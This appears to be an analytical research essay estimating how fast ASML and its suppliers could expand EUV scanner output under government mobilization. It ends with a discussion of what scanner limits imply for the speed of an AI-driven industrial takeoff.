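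This reduces the number of people a mobilization needs, though not by much at first. Doubling shipments in 2027 would raise the number of scanners ever built from about 365 to 495, which cuts labour per machine by 9%. ASML would need 1.8 times as much labour instead of twice as much. If the doubling went on for many years, experience would eventually double every year too, and the workforce would have to grow by only

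$$2^{1-b} \approx 1.6$$

times a year. One-to-one training over two years gives 1.41x, so even an 80 percent curve would not close the gap.

### What learning can't shorten

Wright's law describes labour, and needing fewer hours of labour per scanner raises output only where labour limits it. If Zeiss's measuring instruments are already busy around the clock, faster polishing only means more parts waiting to be measured.

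Some steps also take a fixed time. The clay pots of 1917 needed months to dry, however many the potmakers had made before. For a scanner, a test that runs the light source for two days takes two days on the thousandth machine as well as the first. We can add this fixed time, c, to the formula:

$$y = c + a x^{-b}$$

Suppose a scanner spends 16 weeks in a cabin, including six weeks of tests and waiting that can't be shortened. If the other ten weeks follow an 80% learning curve, they fall to 7.6 between machine 300 and machine 700. The total is then 13.6 weeks, so each cabin produces 18% more scanners, compared with 31% more if all 16 weeks followed the curve. As ASML learns, the fixed six weeks become a larger share of the total, and the curve flattens.

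Evidence on whether real curves flatten in this way is mixed. Colasuonno cites a French study and a Boeing study that both found flattening after enough units, while Alchian saw no sign of it in his wartime data.

Even when a step takes a fixed time, experience can still help if people learn to skip the step or repeat it less often. An ion beam removes material at much the same speed for an expert as for a beginner, but the expert may need fewer rounds of correction and measurement to finish the mirror. Most of the remaining learning at Zeiss is probably of this kind. Fewer rounds would also free up the measuring instruments, so the benefit is greater than the labour saved.

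### New people and new models

New crews need more labour per machine than experienced ones. Colasuonno describes the engineer G. W. Carr's argument that each crew starts the learning curve at its own first unit, even if the crew beside it is on its fifteenth. A rapid expansion adds many new crews at once, which can keep average labour per machine above what the curve predicts for a while. Good instructions and tools reduce the labour newcomers need at the start, but they don't give a new hire all the experience ASML gained from the 300 machines it has already built.

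New models have a similar effect on the parts that change. In a hypothetical case, ASML has built 400 scanners and introduces a model in which a fifth of the work is new. The new work starts again at unit one on an 80 percent curve, so it first takes almost seven times as long as it will at unit 400. The first machine of the new model then needs about 2.2 times as much labour as the last machine of the old model, and the 50th still needs 19% more.

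Whether a state should freeze the design depends on how much better the new model is. If it prints 330 wafers an hour instead of 220, each machine is worth one and a half old ones. In the example, the new model would yield more wafer capacity per hour of labour than the old one from about the ninth machine onwards. If the new model printed only 230 wafers an hour but changed just as much of the scanner, it would not do so until after the 200th machine, or about two years of production at the rates ASML is planning. During a mobilization, ASML should hold back small improvements that disrupt production and introduce them together with a large one.

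## Could a state build a second producer from nothing?

ASML can grow only as fast as a few firms, especially Zeiss, can add instruments and train people. A state with enough money might try to avoid this limit by building a second supply chain, with its own mirror-maker, laser-maker and assembly halls. It would have to copy much more than ASML, because ASML itself makes only about 15% of an EUV scanner, according to VerWey.

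How long it would take to build a second producer depends on how much help the new producer gets. It might have to invent the machine again, or copy it with the help of ASML's former employees. If ASML and its suppliers cooperated fully, handing over drawings and lending staff, the new producer could duplicate their factories. Inventing EUV lithography was slow the first time, and China is now trying to copy the machine.

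### Why EUV took so long to invent

In 1981 American researchers began to study whether low-energy X-rays could form images, mainly for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, thought the same light might print chips. When he presented his first results in 1986, his audience doubted that he had made an image. According to VerWey, engineers at Bell Labs asked the US government to support similar work that year, and reviewers replied that no silicon chip would ever need features as small as 100 nanometres (today's standard EUV scanners print 13-nanometre features).

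EUV became a large industrial project in 1997. The US Department of Energy had stopped funding its EUV programme because of budget cuts, so Intel formed a consortium, EUV LLC. It committed $250 million to continue the work at the department's laboratories and aimed to have a machine on a factory floor by 2004. ASML joined in 1999 but didn't ship its first prototypes until 2006 or its first production model until 2013. Chipmakers began selling products made with EUV in 2019, 22 years after the consortium started and 38 years after the first experiments.

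Some of the delay was technical. In the mid-2000s the light sources were still too weak and wore out too soon, and nobody could reliably make masks without defects. A chip factory also needs a machine that can expose wafers all day for years, which is much harder to build than one that can print a single good pattern. Researchers made the first EUV test chips in 2008 on one of ASML's prototypes, and volume production began 11 years later.

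Chipmakers also had little reason to hurry, because engineers kept finding ways to print finer chips with DUV. Research budgets shrank because chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001. The price of an EUV machine rose from the $15–20 million quoted in 2001 to $120 million in 2010. Nikon, ASML's last competitor, gave up in 2011 as development costs climbed. ASML also ran short of cash. In 2012 it raised money from its customers and offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, whose light source was the last big technical obstacle.

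The world has only one producer partly because of politics. The US government would not let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, and the consortium's former head later wrote that this had prevented healthy competition in EUV.

A government willing to pay for everything could have saved some of these years. Volume production came about seven years after ASML's 2012 offer for Cymer. If ASML had been able to start the same effort in 2006, when it shipped its prototypes, it might have reached volume production around 2013, 16 years after the consortium began. This is a rough guess, because lasers and other parts also improved between 2006 and 2012.

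### China's attempt to copy the machine

China is the only country known to be pursuing an EUV scanner with anything like wartime effort. ASML has never sold one there, because the United States pressed the Netherlands to block exports. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory finished a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but, as of December, had not made a working chip. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team built a much larger machine to get more power.

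Most of what is known about the project comes from a few people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. They said that the government runs it and that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates the firms and research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it. The team includes former ASML engineers, who work under false names. The sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China has been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

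The project also trains about 100 recent graduates by having them take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. This is a sensible way to recover tacit knowledge when the people who have it won't teach. The parts come from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the buyer's identity.

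Optics are the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. A research institute in Changchun got EUV light through the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. This may be partly because the recruits came from ASML, while the people who polish and coat the mirrors work at Zeiss.

Small shortcomings in the mirrors matter because the light bounces off one after another. If each of six projection mirrors reflected 60% of the light instead of 70%, the share reaching the wafer would fall to

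$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.7}\right)^6 \approx 40\%$$

of what it was, before counting any errors in the mirrors' shape.

### What happened in 2026

China has made more visible progress with DUV than with EUV. In July it began producing immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The state-owned maker plans to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The machines still need testing. By comparison, ASML makes about 130 of its most capable DUV machines a year.

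*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the lenses in China's leading machine for DUV, the older technology, came from Zeiss, although Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for such optics. If the report is right, Chinese firms still rely on a foreign supplier for lenses that are easier to make than EUV mirrors.

Huawei's Richard Yu said in September that China was still developing EUV machines and relied on DUV for now, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source; the company says that 90% of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026).

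ASML's commercial source produces about 600 watts, 40 times as much as a 15-watt source. If a Chinese scanner used 15 watts but otherwise matched ASML's, exposing one wafer would take about nine minutes instead of under 14 seconds. The scanner would finish six or seven wafers an hour, compared with 220, so replacing one ASML machine would take more than 30 of them.

Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) say such announcements are partly political. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China may want to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. State-backed researchers also need results to show for their funding. But these motives don't tell us how far the secret Shenzhen project has got, since its staff have strong reasons to keep quiet.

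Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to 2044. The latest dates come from AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The bank UBS considers EUV machines unlikely within ten years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

| Who gives the date | What China would have | When |
|---|---|---|
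| Chinese government's goal, per Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, per Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Patel | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS, per TrendForce | EUV machines | After 2036 |
| AI Futures Project and The Substrate | 5-nm chips in large-scale production | 2037–2044 |

The dates conflict less than they seem to, because making a few working chips is much easier than producing them at scale. ASML's machines took 11 years to get from the first working chips to volume production. If China made its first EUV chips in 2030 and then moved at ASML's pace, it would reach volume production in 2041.

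AI Futures Project and The Substrate based their range on ASML's history in two ways. They judged the Shenzhen prototype to be about as advanced as the machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5-nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. They also added the 23 years from the founding of EUV LLC to 2020 to the start date of China's effort. That gives 2038 if the effort began in 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, and 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

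They treat these dates as a starting point. China can skip some of ASML's dead ends, such as trying xenon in the light source before tin. Its national chip fund also has $48 billion to invest, with lithography among its targets. But ASML had Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led the world in optics and lasers, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university research. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to run unproven domestic scanners in their factories, where most of the remaining faults would appear.

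ASML's timeline includes years when its customers were in no hurry, so I would expect a determined state with equally good suppliers to finish a few years faster. China's suppliers are not as good, which cancels some of that advantage.

### The part the Manhattan Project couldn't make

People have compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, presumably because of its secrecy and priority. The Manhattan Project is also a useful precedent because it began building an enormous factory before anyone could make the factory's most important part.

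Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form the bomb needed. One way to raise that share was to turn uranium into a gas and pump it through a thin barrier with millions of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so the plant had to repeat the step about 3,000 times, according to the Historical Marker Database's *K-25*. The barrier needed uniform holes and had to withstand the gas, which was very corrosive.

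Scientists at Columbia University started work in 1940. Edward Adler, a 26-year-old chemistry teacher who joined them, tried dissolving the zinc out of brass and etching a silver-zinc alloy with acid. *Filtration materials for separating isotopes* reports that none of his attempts had worked by the spring of 1942. He and Henry Norris then developed a more promising nickel barrier, but it was brittle and hard to make evenly.

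President Roosevelt still approved the plant, called K-25, on 28 December 1942, at an estimated cost of $100 million, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical library. Without knowing what the barrier would be, the carmaker Chrysler agreed in April 1943 to build the thousands of metal containers that would hold it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Columbia's laboratories, the engineering firm Kellex and the chemical company Union Carbide all worked on the barrier at the same time, and the Nuclear Museum says all three contributed to the final version. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a factory equipped to make one type, the Norris-Adler barrier. In January 1944 he switched to a newer type made from nickel powder, and workers tore out much of the factory's equipment and started again.

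K-25 began processing uranium in early 1945, just over two years after Roosevelt approved it, and all its stages were running that August. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $512 million, including its first months of operation. The government also paid for two other enrichment methods and used all three in sequence to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

Starting construction early probably saved about a year. If Groves had waited until he chose a barrier in January 1944, and the plant had still taken 25 months to build, it would have begun operating in early 1946. To save that time, he accepted the cost of refitting one factory and the risk that the much larger plant would be useless.

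### How much time can several attempts save?

A scanner has several parts as difficult as the barrier, and a new producer needs all of them. Suppose there are $k$ such parts, and $n$ independent teams work on each one. If every team has a probability $p$ of succeeding within five years, the chance that the producer has every part by then is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^k$$

If a producer needs five parts and each team has an 80% chance of developing its part, one team per part gives a 33% chance of getting all five. Two teams per part raise that to 82%. Doubling the research budget could easily be worth it, since one missing part holds up everything else.

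Extra teams save less time when much of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose every team needs three years to build equipment and run basic tests, followed by a period of uncertain length that averages six years and has the same chance of ending in each month it continues. A single team would take nine years on average. With three teams, the first would finish after an average of five years, and with ten, after 3.6 years. Adding the last seven teams would therefore save only 1.4 years.

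The teams also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Three groups that use the same flawed measuring instrument may all fail. If only 30 people can correct an EUV mirror, dividing them into three teams could slow all three. Chinese media describe two groups developing light sources in parallel, according to Asia Times. Researchers at Tsinghua University are trying to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. Funding several approaches to the light source seems a good use of money, because laser and accelerator physicists are easier to find than mirror specialists.

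### How long would each route take?

The ranges below measure the time from the start of a serious, well-funded effort to regular use of its machines in chip factories. They are judgements based on the cases above.

| Route | What the producer starts with | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing | The knowledge of 1997 and the best suppliers of the time | 14–22 |
| Copying | A known design and ASML's former employees | 10–18 |
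| Duplicating | Full cooperation from ASML and its suppliers | 4–7 |

The upper end of the range for inventing is the time it actually took. The lower end starts from the 16 years it might have taken with an earlier push on the light source, then subtracts two years for parallel attempts. That could be too optimistic, since money can't guarantee that somebody has the right idea.

Counting from 2021, the range for copying puts Chinese volume production between 2031 and 2039. To reach it in 2031, China would have to make working chips in 2028 and then do in three years what took ASML 11. The middle of the range, around 2035, looks more plausible. A country with established, strong optics and laser industries could probably get there faster than China, and one without China's engineers and money would take longer.

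There is no close precedent for duplicating a machine this complicated with the owner's help. The nearest case is Fisher Body, which had almost finished its first copy of Bullard's lathe after five months, but a lathe is far simpler than a scanner. A schedule for a scanner might allow two years for buildings and measuring instruments, while new staff train at Zeiss and ASML. Installing and calibrating the instruments would take another eight months, and the first scanner would start production 17 months after that, for a total of 49 months, or just over four years. If the buildings took four years, as Zeiss's first one at Oberkochen did, the total would be just over six. Early mirrors that failed inspection could add another year.

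This route would need the same instrument-makers and experienced teachers that Zeiss needs to expand. Its output would be small at first. Suppose a project started in 2027 and the new producer made 30 scanners in 2032. If ASML kept growing 1.3x a year, it would be making over 300 by then, so the second producer would add about a tenth. ASML could probably have got more output from the same instruments and people by putting them in its existing suppliers' factories, where new staff could work beside experts.

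A state would do better to duplicate only the parts that limit output, starting with the mirrors. Nikon and Canon are obvious candidates for this work because both still make lithography machines and worked on EUV until 2009 or later, though many of their EUV engineers have probably retired or moved on. A second mirror factory would also be insurance against a serious fire at Zeiss, which could stop the world's production of EUV scanners. Building a replacement from scratch would take years, even with Zeiss's help.

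## What growth rate is plausible under full mobilization?

A second producer would add little before the early 2030s, so output this decade depends on how fast ASML and its existing suppliers can grow. We can estimate this from wartime growth in other industries, or by working out when new mirror plants and newly trained people would start to yield extra scanners. The wartime estimates are much higher, largely because they leave out the delay before new capacity opens.

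### The estimate from other industries

Denain and Rivière found a wartime speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times. Multiplying ASML's planned growth of 1.3x a year by that speed-up would give 1.8x to 2.9x a year. Starting from 65 scanners in 2026, ASML would make about 680 in 2030 at the lower rate and 4,600 at the higher one.

This is an upper range, because the planned 1.3x growth is already a response to the AI boom. ASML's slow growth from 2021 to 2025 is a fairer baseline and gives a range of 1.4x to 2.3x.

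Denain and Rivière's work on robots suggests that even the fairer range should be lowered. They imagined a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. Wartime growth rates implied production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. When they looked at factories and parts instead, they found 5 to 10 million plausible and only 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. One reason for the lower estimates is that the industry would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves two years of fast growth instead of three.

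The scarcest robot parts are precision gears, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise their output 10- to 30-fold. They point out that gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need cleanrooms. EUV mirrors have to be thousands of times more precise, so scanner output should grow by a smaller factor.

### When could growth speed up?

A mobilization that began in January 2027 could do little to raise output that year, because ASML's suppliers would already be making parts for many of the machines due in 2027.

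New plants would take longer still. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing plant is faster. Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. Most of the scanner's critical suppliers are in Europe, so a government trying to expand production quickly should refit existing buildings wherever it can. Even with refitted buildings, Zeiss would have to wait for measuring instruments.

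In the earlier example, all three supplier tiers start expanding in January 2027 and finish in July 2028. Making the mirrors, building them into optics and assembling the scanner take another 12 months, so the first extra machines leave ASML in July 2029. Training specialists takes about as long. If they need two years beside an expert, those who start in January 2027 are ready in January 2029.

Until then, extra output has to come from existing plants and people. Suppose output grows 1.3x in 2027 and 1.5x in 2028, and reaches a wartime rate only in 2029. If that rate is 1.8x to 2.9x a year, ASML would make about 410 to 1,070 scanners in 2030, instead of the 680 to 4,600 it would make if the wartime rate started in 2027. At 1.4x to 2.3x a year, it would make about 250 to 670.

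### Three scenarios

The scenarios below start with 350 scanners installed at the end of 2026. They count each machine in the year it ships and ignore retirements.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Installed at end of 2030 | Growth of base per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial boom | 85 | 110 | 125 | 140 | 810 | 23% |
| State priority | 85 | 128 | 191 | 287 | 1,040 | 31% |
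| War economy | 85 | 128 | 255 | 510 | 1,330 | 40% |

The shipment figure of 85 for 2027 is ASML's plan, and the 110 for 2028 is the increase it was studying in July. The other shipment figures are judgements. The starting base of 350 comes from adding about 70 scanners shipped in 2026 to Patel's estimate of 250 to 300 early that year, so it could be off by 20 or 30.

In the commercial boom, growth slows to 12–14% a year after 2028, because ASML will have filled its existing halls and will need new facilities. This growth estimate may be too cautious. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports record quarterly sales of about €11.7 billion in October, which Xinhua puts at 25% above the previous quarter. ASML plans to update its long-term forecasts on 10 June 2027, providing the first good check on the figures for 2029 and 2030.

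Under state priority, governments guarantee orders and put scanner parts first in the queue, and output grows 1.5x a year from 2028. Under a war economy, output grows no faster in 2028 because the new plants aren't ready, but it then doubles in 2029 and again in 2030.

Both need 128 scanners in 2028, 18 more than the 110 ASML was studying in July. If each machine spends 15.5 weeks in a cabin, making 128 a year would require about 38 cabins, compared with 33 for 110. A state could probably free up the five extra cabins by pausing High-NA production. That option is still open, since Fouquet told investors that ASML was not sacrificing any High-NA supply to make room for other machines, according to Benzinga. Zeiss would also have to make 768 projection mirrors that year instead of 660, probably by running extra shifts and moving staff from High-NA.

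### Why the installed base grows more slowly

In the war economy, yearly output rises sixfold from 2027 to 2030, but the installed base at the end of 2030 is just under four times its size at the end of 2026. More than half of the new scanners ship in 2030. The table shows the base at the end of each year, with its growth over the year in brackets.

| Year | Commercial boom | State priority | War economy |
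|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 435 (24%) | 435 (24%) | 435 (24%) |
| 2028 | 545 (25%) | 563 (29%) | 563 (29%) |
| 2029 | 670 (23%) | 754 (34%) | 818 (45%) |
| 2030 | 810 (21%) | 1,041 (38%) | 1,328 (62%) |

After two years of a war economy, the world would have only 3% more scanners than in a commercial boom, so a government that judged the programme at that point might well cancel it. The gap would grow to 22% after three years and 64% after four.

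Most of the benefit would come after 2030. If output then stayed flat in both cases, there would be about 2,350 scanners at the end of 2032 in the war economy, compared with 1,090 in the commercial boom.

Some of the scanners in the table would still be being shipped or reassembled at the end of 2030. If that takes five months per machine, ASML's field engineers have about 27 scanners in progress at a time in 2026. At 510 a year they would have more than 210, so only about 1,120 of the war economy's 1,330 machines would be ready to print. In the transcript of a July video interview, ASML already credits its installation teams with part of the rise in output (ASML (2026)). A mobilization would need to expand those teams before the extra machines arrived.

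### Could suppliers and staff keep up?

The hardest year is 2029. If new plants ship their first scanners in July, ASML has to rely on existing plants for the first half of the year. At the 2028 rate, it would ship 64 machines by the end of June. It would then have to double its pace to reach 191 for the year, or triple it to reach 255. The jump would be somewhat smaller in practice, because ASML tends to produce faster at the end of each year than at the start, and some of Zeiss's new buildings may open before July. But the war economy would still need to add more mirror capacity than Zeiss had in total in 2028, and the new capacity would have to work almost immediately.

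Staffing is also much harder in the war economy. On an 80% learning curve, labour per scanner falls by 29% from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 under state priority and by 34% in the war economy. Under state priority, output in 2030 would be 4.4 times the 2026 level, so production would need about 3.1 times as much labour as in 2026. The war economy would need 5.2 times as much labour as in 2026.

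If every expert trained one newcomer over two years, there would be only twice as many experts throughout 2030, with a second group still in training. If these trainees did just enough work to make up for their teachers' lost time, less skilled staff would have to take over 36% of the experts' work under state priority and 61% in the war economy. ASML could perhaps divide up its assembly work enough to hand over that much, but Zeiss probably couldn't, because robots already do most of the routine work on its mirrors.

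The state priority numbers therefore look demanding but feasible, while the war economy numbers would require nearly everything to go right. Even a full wartime effort could easily end up with output closer to the state priority row, because the extra money and authority can't speed up mirror-making or training very much. Such an effort would have perhaps a 10% chance of reaching 510 scanners in 2030.

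Under full mobilization, production could plausibly grow 1.3x in 2027, 1.5x in 2028, and 1.5x to 2x a year in 2029 and 2030. That averages 1.45x to 1.67x a year over the four years, which would double production every 16 to 22 months. In the commercial boom, growth averages 1.21x a year and production doubles every 43 months. The upper average of 1.67x is close to the 1.7x that the engine maker Pratt & Whitney managed early in the Korean War while it waited for machine tools.

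These estimates, like Denain and Rivière's, assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion. AI that could design better polishing methods or train new workers might raise the range.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

The next table shows how many scanners would be working or ready to install at the end of 2030 as one assumption is changed at a time. The last row leaves out scanners that would have no factory to be installed in.

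| Assumption | Commercial boom | State priority | War economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenarios | 810 | 1,040 | 1,330 |
| Mobilization begins in January 2025 | 810 | 1,140 | 1,720 |
| New optics arrive a year later | 780 | 880 | 950 |
| Chip factories open a year late for extra machines | 810 | 890 | 960 |

**An earlier start.** If governments had begun in January 2025, the plants and people that the original scenarios get in 2029 would be ready in 2027. In the war economy scenario, output doubles in 2027 and 2028 and then grows 1.5x a year. In the state priority scenario, it grows 1.5x a year throughout. The base at the end of 2026 stays at 350, because low-NA output grew about 1.5x that year anyway, as fast as the scenarios assume for the second year of a mobilization.

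The two extra years would have given the war economy nearly 400 more scanners by the end of 2030. But in early 2025 customers were ordering few machines, and packaging and memory were limiting AI chip production, so governments would have had to pay for mirror plants long before mirrors were in short supply.

Starting later would add fewer scanners for the same reason. A mobilization that began in January 2029 and followed the same schedule would not affect that year's shipments. Growth of 1.5x in 2030 would bring output to about 188 scanners, so the world would have fewer than 50 more than in the commercial boom.

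A longer delay in optics would hold output at its 2028 level throughout 2029. Each later year's growth would then be what the scenario had planned for the year before. The war economy scenario would produce about 380 fewer scanners, two and a half times the number ASML plans to build in 2026 and 2027 combined, and would end up with fewer than the state priority scenario would have without a delay. Since all the optics come from Zeiss, a fault in one new kind of measuring instrument could cause a delay of this size.

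**Chip factories may not be ready.** Chipmakers are planning space for roughly the number of scanners in the commercial boom. The last row assumes that this space is ready on time, but that any additional scanners wait a year after shipping for space. In the war economy, about 370 scanners would then be in storage at the end of 2030, worth about $110 billion at $300 million each. A state could avoid this by starting to build the cleanrooms in 2027 or 2028, before it knew whether the scanners would arrive.

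If the optics and the chip factories were both a year late, the war economy would have about 830 usable scanners at the end of 2030, hardly more than the commercial boom would have if it went to plan.

### Published forecasts

No published forecast covers EUV production under full mobilization, but several cover parts of the question. Patel's forecast of about 700 scanners at the end of 2030 is the lowest, 110 fewer than in the commercial boom scenario. The JPMorgan analysts cited by Insider Monkey thought ASML might exceed 110 machines in 2028, which would bring the commercial boom scenario closer to the state priority scenario that year.

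ASML expects wafer capacity to grow faster than the number of machines, because the average machine it ships in 2027 will be about 12% faster than in 2026. If every scanner shipped from 2027 to 2030 were 12% more productive than those already installed, total wafer capacity would grow by 25% a year in the commercial boom, 34% under state priority and 43% in the war economy, which is two or three percentage points faster than the number of scanners would grow. Upgrades to older machines would increase capacity further. ASML expects revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines to rise by more than 30% in 2026, but revenue doesn't measure how many extra wafers customers get.

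*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, one of which is a massive increase in the production of chips and electric power. It gives that step a 46% chance, assuming that the earlier steps, such as inventing the algorithms, succeed and that the world builds chip factories far faster than it did in 2023.

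The 46% mostly reflects uncertainty about how many chips such AI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought manufacturing them would be easy if it took about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it took about a billion. Epoch AI estimates that the world's factories finished 445,000 3-nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so 100,000 is about three weeks of production.

Printing a billion advanced wafers would take the war economy's 1,330 scanners about 25 years, even if they did no work for memory. At Patel's 75 wafers an hour and 20 EUV passes per wafer, one scanner can print about 29,500 advanced wafers a year, so all 1,330 could print about 39 million.

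Continued growth would shorten that. If the number of scanners in the commercial boom kept growing by 23% a year after 2030, they could print about 1.1 billion wafers from 2031 to 2042. By 2042 there would be 9,700 scanners, and ASML would be adding about 1,800 a year. By Patel's figures, three and a half scanners supply the chips for $50 billion worth of data centres each year. Building data centres for the chips from 9,700 scanners would cost about $140 trillion a year at today's prices, more than the whole world economy now produces. This supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's view that a billion wafers would demand "gargantuan investments", and suggests that buyers would run out of money before ASML reached a physical limit on building scanners.

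## What would this mean for the speed of a hardware-limited takeoff?

A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very quickly, usually because AI has begun to improve AI. It is hardware-limited if its speed depends on how fast industry can produce computing hardware. In the three scanner scenarios, the number of scanners in use grows by 23% to 40% a year, doubling every 2 to 3.5 years. A takeoff limited by scanner production would be slow compared with recent AI progress. Whether scanner production would be the limit depends on how much AI can gain from better software and chips, and on how much AI labour could speed up ASML and its suppliers.

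### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress in three ways, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It could develop better AI software, including training methods and data; design better chips and ways of making them; and, with robots, build and run more chip factories. Each would lead to more capable AI, which could then do more of the same work. The paper gives rough numbers for each of these feedback loops.

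| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to change the factories, then many months to print the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Progress accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of the result for each doubling of research effort, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could easily slow down instead. Chip production is more likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots. These odds don't account for regulation or war.

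Only the production loop waits directly on new scanners. Better software runs on chips that data centres already have.

Scanners partly limit the speed of the chip-technology loop. A factory can often print a better design with the scanners it has, as happened when Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell within one generation of manufacturing, but printing the new chips still takes scanner time. Suppose a million AI chips are in use and factories can print another million each year. If designers double the performance of new chips, total computing after one year equals that of three million old chips instead of two million, a gain of 50%. After two years the gain is 67%. With more scanners, the gain would approach 100% sooner.

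Forethought also counts ASML's own research as chip technology, so fitting a stronger light source to existing scanners belongs to this loop. That upgrade would raise printing capacity without any new scanners.

### The case for fast physical growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that physical production could eventually grow very fast too. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines build almost anything, perhaps doubling in number within days or weeks.

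They think AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people who had lost office jobs took up manual work.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for the robot stage. American manufacturers own about twice as much physical capital as the value they add in a year, so if their whole output were new capital, they would need about two years to double their stock. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would shorten this. They acknowledge that complex factories often take more than a year to build, though very ambitious projects have taken less.

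Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure by a more detailed method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He starts with US government tables of what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017, and with data on their equipment and buildings. He then calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if robots and computers replaced the workers and the industries reinvested everything they made.

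With one industry the answer is simple. If $100 worth of machines makes $60 worth of new machines a year, after replacing those that wear out, the stock grows by 60% a year. With many industries the condition is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials industries use per unit of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and K gives the capital they need per unit of output. The output left after materials and replacements goes into new capital, which lets output grow at the rate g. Binder solves for g and for the mix of industries that can sustain it.

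He finds that a fully automated economy with the best mix could double in about a year, or well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces old capital. Building more factories makes little sense now without people to staff them, but full automation would remove that limit.

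The best mix contains far more machinery and metal than today's economy, so the economy would first have to shift toward it. Electricity is the slowest important industry to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. In Binder's model, electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

Binder's calculation describes what industry could do after full automation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is.

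### Would chips hold it back?

A reader of Binder's analysis objected that leading-edge chips might be the main obstacle to such growth, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders could compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry more. He conceded that he might have missed a chip bottleneck because it was "hidden within a larger sector".

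That concession matters because a model that tracks only total output can miss a bottleneck in one part of the industry. Suppose 95% of an electronics industry's output can double every year, while the other 5%, leading-edge chips, grows only 1.5x. Total output would grow 1.975x in the first year, so the model would show almost no problem. But if every robot needs one of those chips, the number of robots can't grow faster than 1.5x a year. After four years, there would be enough chips for about five times as many robots as at the start, while the rest of the industry could supply parts for 16 times as many.

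Binder's model averages this way. His data on capital cover only about 70 broad industries, so the model assigns a leading-edge chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general. His model of the transition also uses only 71 industries, and neither version has a separate entry for EUV mirrors.

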